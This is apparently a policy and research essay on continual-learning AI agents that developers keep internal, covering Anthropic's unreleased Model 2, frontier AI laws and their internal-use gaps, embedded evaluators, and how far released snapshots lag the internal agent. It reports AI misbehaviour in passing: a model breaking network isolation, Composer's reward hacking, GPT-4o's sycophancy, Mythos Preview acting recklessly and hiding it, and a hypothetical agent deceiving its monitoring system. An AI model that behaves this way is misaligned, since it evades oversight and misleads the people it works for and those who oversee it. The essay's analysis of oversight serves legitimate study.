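Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the clearest known case of a company keeping a strong model for itself. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to release. No published account describes Model 2 as a continual learner, so it is evidence about what companies do with strong models in general.

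Model 2 is usually compared with Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes a passage that describes Model 2 as better in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes another passage that describes it as a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many tasks relevant to internal use".

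In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz highlights two differences between Model 2 and Mythos 5. Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, a lead he equates to about a month of progress. On a test of internal research work, Model 2 scores 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

The test appears to be CoBench, described in Anthropic's system card. The model gets a past copy of the company's code, logs, messages and documents, and has to find the cause of a real problem that Anthropic's engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

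So Model 2's lead was small in general and larger in the work that Anthropic most wants to speed up, as we would expect if Apollo's argument is right. But one test is little evidence, and part of the gap may come from a weak result for Mythos 5, which scored below the older Mythos Preview's 54.8% on that test.

Anthropic staff use both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. SiliconANGLE specifies that the data includes AI training data. Model 2 can therefore affect models that customers will use, even if they never use Model 2 itself.

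Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release. Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* says the company considers the model too powerful for the public, which isn't the reason Anthropic gave. Xataka also reports that Anthropic didn't run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it didn't plan to release the model.

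Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons. The model may be too specialised or too dangerous to sell, or Anthropic may not want to help its competitors. He adds that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5, which would make launching another expensive model less attractive.

Anthropic's explanation is the only first-hand one, and it is plausible. It covers why the company had no release planned at the start, but not why it held back a model that its staff found so useful. Most likely, the gain was too small to justify the expense of testing, safeguarding and serving one more model when others were nearly ready. If so, Model 2 shows that a company can lose little by withholding a model with a small lead. It is weak evidence of whether a company would withhold a model that was far ahead of everything on sale.

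The general lead may already have disappeared by 1 September. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an index score of 161.98, about 2.5 points above Mythos 5, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and the company recalculates the index with each new model. In the same document, Anthropic confirmed that Mythos 5.1 was not Model 2 and that the company still had no plans to release Model 2 publicly.

Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest models can be released safely. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, both companies are debating whether to keep those models internal or open them only for certain uses, such as business work and scientific research.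 Neither has made a decision. It isn't clear whether Model 2 is one of these models.

OpenAI has also disclosed an internal research model, after the model broke through the company's network isolation. There is no public comparison of that model with OpenAI's products like the one for Model 2. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it, and other companies may have similar models that they haven't described.

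### Pressure from open-weight models

A company can't keep a technique scarce if others give it away. A simple illustration shows when this would matter to a closed developer.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that closed models led open ones by about four months. Suppose open-weight developers adopt unbounded learning, and it improves their agents by as much as D months of ordinary progress. The closed developer has the same technique but withholds it from customers. The lead of its public products is then:

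Lead in months = 4 − D

The closed products are still two months ahead if D is 2, but they are two months behind if D is 6, which gives customers a reason to leave.

The main omission here is the benefit that released snapshots get from the internal learner. Each snapshot includes what the agent has learned so far, and the agent may also have sped up the research behind the next model. If these benefits are worth S months, the lead becomes 4 − D + S. With D at 6 and S at 3, the closed products are one month ahead again, and the company can still keep its learner internal.

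S can't make up for everything, because a snapshot has no information about a particular customer's work. An open learner that has been learning in a hospital's billing office for a year may outperform a generally better snapshot there, unless the snapshot can learn enough from notes.

D won't be fixed either. It could grow as an agent accumulates experience, or fall below zero if learning new skills damages old ones. Some customers would also pay for a slightly weaker product if it came with support and a vendor they could hold legally responsible.

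The starting gap is also uncertain. Mathur reports that Amodei puts American models 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This estimate compares countries rather than closed and open models, but it shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. If the gap were nine months, a D of 6 would still leave the closed developer three months ahead.

On these numbers, the conjecture that strong learners will stay inside depends on D staying below 4 + S.

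### Whether notes are enough

D is large only if changing the weights gives an agent a big advantage over writing things down. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks it does for open-ended discovery. People who start a new science invent concepts, become fluent in them, and use them to invent more. This fluency comes from lasting changes in their brains. A model with fixed weights can write a new idea in its notes, but it has to work the idea out again each time it reads them, using only the understanding it got from training. Byrnes expects this to stop working as new ideas accumulate, each building on earlier ones.

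He also doubts that a developer can avoid the problem by training a fixed model to imitate a long-term learner. To predict what a learner would know after millions of weight updates, the model would in effect have to carry out those updates itself. It is more practical to run the real learning process, which changes the weights.

Some evidence on current models fits his argument. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 with biology experts, the model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely came up with an approach the reviewers considered new. METR tested the model before release and found it especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success, but below expert level on two tasks that needed more judgement and open-ended reasoning.

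But a fixed model can be unoriginal for many reasons, and nobody repeated the tests with a version that could update its weights. Models also keep improving without such updates. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 reasons better on new problems in maths and science, and unwire.hk reports major advances in both fields for the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, which it does not describe as continual learners.

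The case for text rests on more ordinary work, where much of what a new employee has to learn is already in manuals, old emails and colleagues' answers. A model with a long context window can read a great deal of this before starting. CoBench is a fair test of this ability because its problems are specific to one company and the model has to find what it needs in that company's files. If Mowshowitz's figures do come from CoBench, Mythos 5 solved about half of the problems and Model 2 more than 60%, without either having to retrain itself on the company's work.

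Text also has a commercial advantage, because when a better model comes out, the customer can give it the old notes and skill files on the first day. Weight changes don't transfer, so the customer has to repeat the training on the new model or stay with the old one. As long as new models appear every few months, many customers would probably prefer the notes.

Some skills are hard to write down. A page of advice doesn't make anyone a good chess player, and an inspector who can hear that a machine is about to fail may be unable to explain how. If many jobs depend on such skills, agents that update their weights could do those jobs much better than agents that rely on written notes. The weight-editing experiment by Fan and colleagues doesn't settle whether this is so, because it dealt mainly with maths and its gains didn't accumulate.

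Each answer leads to a different distribution of agents:

| Where weight updates help | Size of D | Where learning agents would run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly anywhere | Near zero | Agents with notes run everywhere, and companies keep strong models inside only for other reasons |
| Mainly in discovery | Small for most customers, large for research organisations | Unbounded learners run inside developers and at a few trusted partners, while everyone else gets snapshots with notes |
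| In most skilled jobs | Large for most customers | Unbounded learners run inside developers and in public use, because closed developers lose customers if they hold them back |

Products on sale in late 2026 are closest to the first row, since they learn mostly through text and customers buy them anyway. Those sales are weak evidence about the future, because customers can't yet choose a strong learner that updates its weights. If Byrnes is right, the second row probably comes next, and AI developers would notice the change in their own research before anyone could see it in a product.

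The arrangement in the second row might not last. Drug companies, chip designers and materials firms would all pay a lot for an agent that was much better at discovery. Each new trusted partner would bring the developer revenue and experience it couldn't get from its own work, so the number of partners would tend to grow.

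## What the law asks before release and during internal use

Competition pushes companies both to use learning agents internally and to release them, and the law makes both somewhat harder. The main rules are the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All of them impose their heaviest requirements when a developer releases a model. The state laws also lightly regulate internal use, but it is unclear how far the EU Act covers it.

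### The rules and their dates

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the thresholds in the other two states as materially identical.

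A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. When it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments. The system cards that companies already issue can serve as these reports. For internal use, the developer must send a state agency a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months.

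California's duties began on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July with the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the yearly audit aren't due until 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate start date for the quarterly summaries, so they appear to begin in 2027. That text is the version the state senate passed, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment.

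The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories write a general safety framework and give regulators a detailed Model Report on each systemic-risk model they place on the market.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
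|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 |
| Due at release | Model Report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Due during internal use | Risk assessment throughout the model's life, if the Act applies | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | As in New York, plus a yearly audit |
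| Change that requires a new report | Material change in capabilities, in the developer's judgement | "Substantially modified" version, by the developer's criteria | As in California | As in California |
| Who sees the internal information | EU regulators | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general; the public sees a redacted audit |
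| Deadline for serious incidents | Set by the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

Article 101 of the Act sets the European fine and, under the original timetable, applies from 2 August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The state penalties apply to missing documents, late incident reports, misleading statements and breaches of the developer's own framework. None of the three state laws lets officials halt a model because it is dangerous.

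Federal action could change what developers must do. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Illinois lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary.

### Unclear scope

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how these laws handle internal deployment: unclear scope, assessment at fixed moments, and regulators' lack of information. Their review predates the Illinois act, but the same problems mostly apply there.

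The state laws require a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risks when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". None of the statutes defines "extensively", so it is unclear which internal uses are covered. The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. If ten researchers let an agent run all of the company's training jobs, for example, the agent has few users but the company relies on it heavily.

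The word "extensive" limits only the review before internal use. The quarterly summaries and the part of the framework on managing internal risk are required whether or not the use is extensive. But the summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the statutes don't specify how often a developer must make one, so the developer decides that in its framework. If it commits to one assessment a year, three of its four quarterly summaries may contain nothing new.

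The EU Act could also apply to internal models, though less directly. Giving staff an agent counts as "putting into service", because Article 3(11) includes supplying a system for one's own use. The duties for general-purpose models, however, apply to models that a company places on the market. Under Recital 97, if a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. An agent with tools and access to the company's network is such a system. Kwon and Casper, drawing on Pistillo's analysis, conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational internal use this way.

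A developer could object that a recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. Recital 97 also makes an exception for a developer's own model when it is used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That exception probably covers an agent that drafts minutes for staff meetings but not one that writes the training code for next year's commercial model, although a company could argue that people would have written the code anyway. The route also depends on use in the EU, so a developer whose staff run the agent only in California has a further reason to say that the Act doesn't apply.

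The research exemptions seem less promising for the developer. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, so it stops applying once the agent starts doing real work. Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read this as covering models made for safety experiments but not agents that speed up commercial development, though they describe the boundaries as untested.

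### Assessment at fixed moments

A developer needs to do a new assessment when it replaces a frozen model, but there is no equally obvious time to reassess an agent that keeps learning. The state laws require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, and they leave it to the developer to decide what counts as substantial modification.

Suppose a developer treats a 5% gain on a capability test as substantial, and each nightly update raises the agent's score by 0.2%. If the developer compares each version with the previous night's, no update reaches 5%, even though the score rises by almost 20% over 90 nights (1.002^90 ≈ 1.197). If the developer instead compares each version with the last one it assessed, the agent passes 5% on the 25th night. A published framework could use either method, and a reader might not notice the difference.

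The EU Code is more specific. Signatories must reassess when training compute, running compute or the agent's permissions cross certain thresholds, and must update the Model Report when capabilities change materially, for example through new tools. But the developer still decides whether a change has undermined its earlier safety case, and it sets its own risk tiers. Kwon and Casper point out that the developer could class internal use as a lower-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards.

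The Code's mention of tools makes it a better fit for the agents of 2026, which learn mostly through text. The state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and they don't mention memory files or skill files. Memory alone made Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse far fewer harmful requests. It is doubtful that this agent would count as a substantially modified *model*, even though its behaviour changed more than a model's behaviour does between many releases.

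### What regulators can find out

Regulators depend almost entirely on the developer for information about an internal agent. The state agencies receive summaries rather than test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in California or New York for independently checking those summaries. New York's register of developers, which requires a statement every two years, lists the companies covered but not the systems they are running.

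A power to demand documents doesn't solve this problem, because officials have to know what to ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights. But if a company has never released its model, the department may not know it exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

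Employees can fill part of the gap by reporting serious dangers. California and Illinois protect those who do, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an agent behaving oddly might not qualify, and would then have to rely on general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

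### One agent under all four laws

A hypothetical large developer has staff in California, New York, Illinois and Ireland. On 1 January it starts using a new agent internally and retrains the agent's weights every night on that day's work. Nobody outside the company has access until 31 March, when it sells a snapshot of the agent. The company has signed the EU Code and published its frameworks. The example assumes every law is fully in force, although as of December 2026 New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, and Illinois's framework and audit duties are more than a year away.

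| When | What falls due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January | Statements to New York and Illinois naming the company, its owners and its contacts | The two state agencies, which publish a list of developers |
| 1 January | A risk review under the company's framework if internal use will be "extensive"; EU model duties if the disputed route applies | Nobody outside under the state laws; possibly EU regulators |
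| Each night until 30 March | A new assessment only if the company's own criteria require one | Nobody outside |
| About 31 March | Summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | Three state agencies, confidentially |
| 31 March | Transparency report on the snapshot; EU Model Report | The public; EU regulators |
| Once a year | Illinois audit, with a redacted copy due within 30 days after the company receives it | The auditor sees the originals; the state and the public see the redacted copy |

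Even if the EU AI Act covers the agent, it isn't clear what the company must disclose during the first three months. If the internal model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, a Model Report would seem to be due on 1 January. But Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the general safety framework for internal systems, because the Code ties the detailed reports to market release.

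By 31 March the agent has had 89 nightly updates, and the public report covers only one of the resulting versions, the snapshot being released. In that report, the company need not disclose how many updates there were, which ones it reversed, what the agent was allowed to do on the company's network, or which version staff use on the day of release. State officials may know somewhat more if the company assessed internal risk during the quarter, but they receive the conclusions at about the time the snapshot goes on sale, when any harm from the January version would already have happened.

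Incident reports could bring information out sooner, but the state laws define incidents narrowly. Suppose a thief copies the agent's weights on 10 February and the company discovers the theft that day. Under all three state laws, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the company may have nothing to report yet. The EU Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even for models they never release, so a signatory might have to report the same theft in Europe if the Code covers the model.

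Suppose instead that on 10 February engineers catch the agent deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary work. The company would have to report this, even if no one was injured, if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The report would be due by 13 February in New York and Illinois and by 25 February in California. The company would not have to report an agent that had only become less cautious, as most did in the drift experiments.

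The Illinois audit is the most likely way for an outsider to examine the three months in detail. The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the job, though the company may restrict copying and note-taking. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the act and its own framework, not whether the agent was safe. If the framework does not cover small nightly changes, a company can pass the audit without having examined their combined effect.

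### Products that keep learning after release

The rules on released products assume that the model a customer uses is the one the developer assessed. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, explains that this assumption fails if use changes a model's abilities or tendencies, because each user could then end up with a different model. A university laboratory might gradually teach its copy something dangerous, or a customer might unintentionally erode a safeguard.

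Thresholds based on computing power would miss most of these changes. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Retraining a model with 27 billion weights on a billion tokens of a customer's records therefore takes about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/600,000 of the state threshold. SB 53 counts fine-tuning by the developer towards the threshold, but retraining someone else's model doesn't make a customer a frontier developer.

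Suppose instead that the developer hosts 1,000 learning copies, one for each customer, and all of them change every night. The developer is arguably making modified versions available to third parties each time, and might have to publish a new transparency report whenever a copy changes substantially. It could also argue that it deployed the model only once and that the customers' work changed it afterwards. The statutes don't specify which view is correct. A company can avoid the question by selling frozen snapshots, which gives it one more reason to use the learning agent only internally.

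Responsibility for harm is also harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The insurance agent may have had no way to recognise the change, and the developer, which knows most about such risks, no longer controls how the model develops. New York's act does not settle who is responsible, since it allows a developer to argue that someone else caused the harm.

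This also weakens the case for a popular alternative, regulating the company rather than each model. A developer's good practices do less to protect the public if the important changes happen after release. Regulators could require monitoring of each customer's copy, but that would mean watching the customer's work, which would reduce the customer's privacy. They could also limit how far a developer lets its product change. Wilf-Townsend raises this possibility but doesn't propose a particular rule. Bounded updates are the obvious technical way to set such a limit. Neither remedy would work for downloadable models.

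### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access to its models and safety work from inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

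Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

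Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. An intermediate level of access, still in development, would let evaluators publish without approval but give them less information than METR has.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He accepts that they plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which suggests that the accord requires less than the September pledges. He hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access.

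Embedded evaluators could examine a learning agent directly at different times, which none of the statutes requires. A METR employee with a login, for example, could look at an internal agent in February and again in March instead of waiting for a summary. Whether that would reveal drift depends partly on the restrictions. If Anthropic treated an agent's method of updating its weights as part of its architecture, METR could observe how the agent behaves but might not be able to check how it learns.

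Another concern is that evaluators may not be independent, because the companies choose them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, although Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Illinois's audits have a similar weakness because the developer selects and pays the auditor, although neither is allowed a financial interest in the other and payment can't depend on the result.

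A company can also abandon a voluntary arrangement. State law can make the pledges firmer, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into its framework, withdrawing that access without first revising the framework could violate SB 53. Anthropic could still revise the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

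### How the rules affect where agents run

Duties that apply at release make internal use more attractive, though probably not by much under state law. A transparency report costs little to write. Testing is expensive, and a company can skip some of it for an unreleased model, as Anthropic reportedly did with Model 2. Skipping tests saves money whether the law or the company's own policy requires them. California's maximum penalty equals about a day and a half of rent for the company in the earlier example, which could rent out its agents for $20 million a month.

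Kwon and Casper warn that developers may keep their most capable systems internal, where oversight is weakest. So far, commercial reasons alone seem enough to explain such decisions. European rules could matter more because their fines are larger and their duties more detailed. A developer can avoid most of those duties by not releasing its model, unless Recital 97 is read to apply them to internal use. That reading would make the legal advantage of internal use much smaller, at least for agents that work in Europe.

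The state duties on internal use narrow the advantage a little. Quarterly summaries take some staff time, and the Illinois audit will take more. Neither requires a developer to test an internal agent as thoroughly as a product. Kwon and Casper argue that comparable systems should meet the same safety and security requirements whether they are deployed internally or externally. The options they discuss include starting a developer's duties when an agent does work the company relies on, or when its total computing use passes a fixed limit. Regulators could verify a computing limit more easily, but it would apply to an agent that summarises meetings for thousands of staff sooner than to one that occasionally changes the company's security settings.

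None of the four laws limits the internal lead, which is the gap between the internal agent and the newest released version. One assumption behind the conjecture that strong learners will stay internal therefore still holds in December 2026. If a new rule allowed a lead of at most three months, a company whose internal agent was six months ahead could release a newer snapshot sooner, with less time to test it, or slow the internal agent's learning until its products caught up. The choice would depend largely on its rivals. A company with a close competitor would probably release sooner, because slowing its own research could also put it behind on the next model.

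Under the state laws, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, even a single customer. If a limit on the internal lead used the same definition, a developer could comply by giving its newest agent to one trusted partner while everyone else kept using the old snapshot.

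## How released snapshots trail the internal agent

A company that keeps its learning agent internal and sells frozen copies decides how old those copies are and how thoroughly to test them, because the law doesn't limit how far the internal agent can get ahead of them.

### From the internal agent to a released copy

Suppose a company's agent retrains its weights every night and writes notes and small tools as it works. On 1 March, engineers copy it and switch off learning in the copy. After a month of testing, the company releases the copy on 1 April. The original has kept working, so it is 31 nights of learning ahead of the version customers receive. The engineers take another copy in May.

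A snapshot must include the agent's weights, and with them whatever it learned through weight updates, good or bad. But the company will usually remove the agent's notes, which may contain research secrets and passwords. It may also leave out many tools that would be useless to anyone else, such as scripts that start training jobs on its own servers.

Removing these things can change the agent's behavior. Suppose the internal agent has learned to delete old files without asking because the company backs up its servers every hour, and a note records that reason. The released copy keeps the habit in its weights but loses the note, so it could delete the files of a customer who has no backups. Testers will catch this only if they run the copy in conditions like the customer's.

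If an agent learns only through text, removing all its notes and skill files leaves just the model it started with. To pass on what the agent has learned, the company has to choose which files to include. People can read those files before they are released, and the company can send out a useful one the next day without releasing a new model.

The released copy may also be able to learn. Its age then becomes a poor guide to its ability, because after a year of customs paperwork it may handle customs better than the newer agent inside the company. Learning also makes the copy harder to update, because the customer will want to keep its notes when the next snapshot arrives, and the new weights will then be using notes written by the old ones. If 1,000 customers do this, there are 1,000 combinations of notes and weights, none of which the developer has tested.

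### How old the public version is

Suppose the company takes a snapshot every T months and needs E months to test each one. A snapshot is E months old on the day of its release. It stays on sale for T months until the next one replaces it, by which time it is E + T months old. Its age rises steadily between those two values, so:

Average age of the public version = E + T/2

To convert this internal lead from time into capability, we need a rate of progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has recently risen by about 15 points a year at the frontier, or 1.25 points a month.

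| Time between snapshots (T) | Testing time (E) | Age of the public version | Average age | Average lead on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 1 to 3 months | 2 months | 2.5 points |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 to 9 months | 6 months | 7.5 points |
| 1 month | 3 months | 3 to 4 months | 3.5 months | 4.4 points |

The table is an illustration that assumes the internal agent improves steadily, releases are regular and every snapshot passes its tests. A failed test can add a lot to the lead. With T at 2 and E at 1, a company that rejects one snapshot and waits for the next keeps selling the old version until it is five months old instead of three. This delay gives managers a reason to pass a doubtful snapshot.

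Irregular releases also raise the average age of the public version. If the gaps between releases alternate between one month and three, the mean gap is still two months, but the public version is 2.25 months old on average instead of 2, because more of the time falls in the long gaps.

The number of testing teams limits how often a company can release. If k teams each test one snapshot at a time, they finish k snapshots every E months, so T cannot fall below E/k. The schedule in the last row of the table requires three teams, because each snapshot takes three months to test and a new one arrives every month. Hiring more teams would allow more frequent releases, but the public version would still be at least three months old.

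If the internal agent speeds up the company's own research, progress won't be steady. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, a company called OpenBrain updates the weights of its Agent-2 every day, training each version on data the previous one generated. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 yet, officially because of the dangers, but also to focus on using it for AI research. The public has Agent-1, released about a year earlier, and the cheaper Agent-1-mini.

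In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of AI progress. Overall progress would then be about twice as fast as normal (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2), and a two-month lag would equal 5 points on Epoch's index instead of 2.5. If OpenBrain releases no snapshot of Agent-2, the lead also grows by a month every month. The scenario is fictional, so it can illustrate how a lead might widen but isn't evidence that one will.

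### More testing or a smaller lead

Suppose a company has three testing teams that can work on the same snapshot in parallel. If it releases every month and tests each version for one month, each version gets three team-months of testing, and the internal agent's lead over the released version averages 1.5 months. If it releases every six months and tests each version for three, each version gets nine team-months, three times as much, but the average lead is six months, four times as long.

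Teams can't always divide the work like this. Ten people can check ten times as many answers in a day as one person, but they can't find out in a day how an agent behaves after six weeks on one project. Tests of long tasks therefore set a minimum for E that extra staff won't reduce.

Frequent releases have some safety advantages. Each version differs less from the last, so testers can focus on what has changed, provided they also compare it with a much older version to catch slow drift. Outsiders see something close to the current internal agent and may notice faults the company missed, though this makes customers part of the testing and exposes them to those faults.

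A company could also narrow the lead by making staff use the latest released snapshot and running the learner only in a closed test environment. The company's own work would then depend on a version that had passed its tests. But the company would give up most of the benefit of internal use, and a rival without this restriction would get ahead.

### Release schedules in practice

Cursor's Composer is the closest existing product to a learning agent with a very short release cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle, which takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to update the model's weights. It then runs test suites to check that the new version isn't significantly worse, and releases it.

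Each version learns from public use of the one before, so customers get the newest weights within hours, and this process gives the internal agent almost no lead over the released version. It also leaves only hours for testing. In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

Composer learned two ways to cheat in the same cycle. Engineers had been discarding training examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This second habit would have sharply reduced the number of edits, but the team noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

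Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and react when it isn't. That is a fair point about faults users can see, but users may still react well to a coding agent that leaves a subtle security hole.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o less often. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024, roughly one every ten weeks. It began releasing another on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

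The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. Each change in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

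A longer test period wouldn't have helped much if testers had spent it running the same tests. E measures only the length of testing and doesn't account for its quality. The episode also gives some support to frequent contact with outsiders, since a few days of public use settled a question that the company's own review had left open.

OpenAI could undo the damage quickly because it had a fixed earlier version to return to. A released agent that keeps notes would be harder to restore. If a flattering version had noted that a user's business plan was brilliant, the restored version would still read that note. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. After a rollback, a company would also have to decide which notes to delete, including some that customers want to keep.

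### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was not a continual learner, but its dates show how long staff can use a frontier system before anyone else does. According to Anthropic's system card, an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. The card is dated 7 April, 42 days later, when Anthropic announced a release to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic held back wider public access for about four months.

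The 42 days overstate the age of the released snapshot, because staff began with an early version and Anthropic must have taken the final snapshot later, after more training. Unless the card states otherwise, its test results come from that final snapshot with safeguards in place. Some tests used the version without safeguards, and the alignment chapter also covers behaviour in earlier snapshots.

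Before using Mythos Preview widely inside the company, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review for some assurance that the model wouldn't damage its systems. It had never held such a review before internal use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledges that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The company had been concerned about long tasks on networked machines, which are hard to reproduce in a short review.

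Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of Claude Mythos Preview. According to a passage from the system card, quoted in the post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff often gave the model more access than its predecessors and checked on it less often because it was so reliable. In rare cases it acted recklessly to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide this. Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved but didn't claim that such behaviour had disappeared.

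Staff therefore used the worse versions after one day of review, while partners received the better version after several more weeks of testing and correction. Internal use was a large part of the testing, which makes a released snapshot safer but exposes people inside the company to new faults first. One model is too little evidence of a general pattern. The difference would be larger for a fast learner, because its internal version would keep changing after the release.

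### What a passed test leaves open

Even a thorough test of a snapshot reveals little about how the original agent behaves after the copy is made. If the March copy in the earlier example passes on 1 April, the company learns only how its internal agent behaved a month ago. If the copy fails, staff have been using an agent with the same fault for a month. Retraining the copy until it passes would protect customers but leave the fault in the original, and the next snapshot would have it too.

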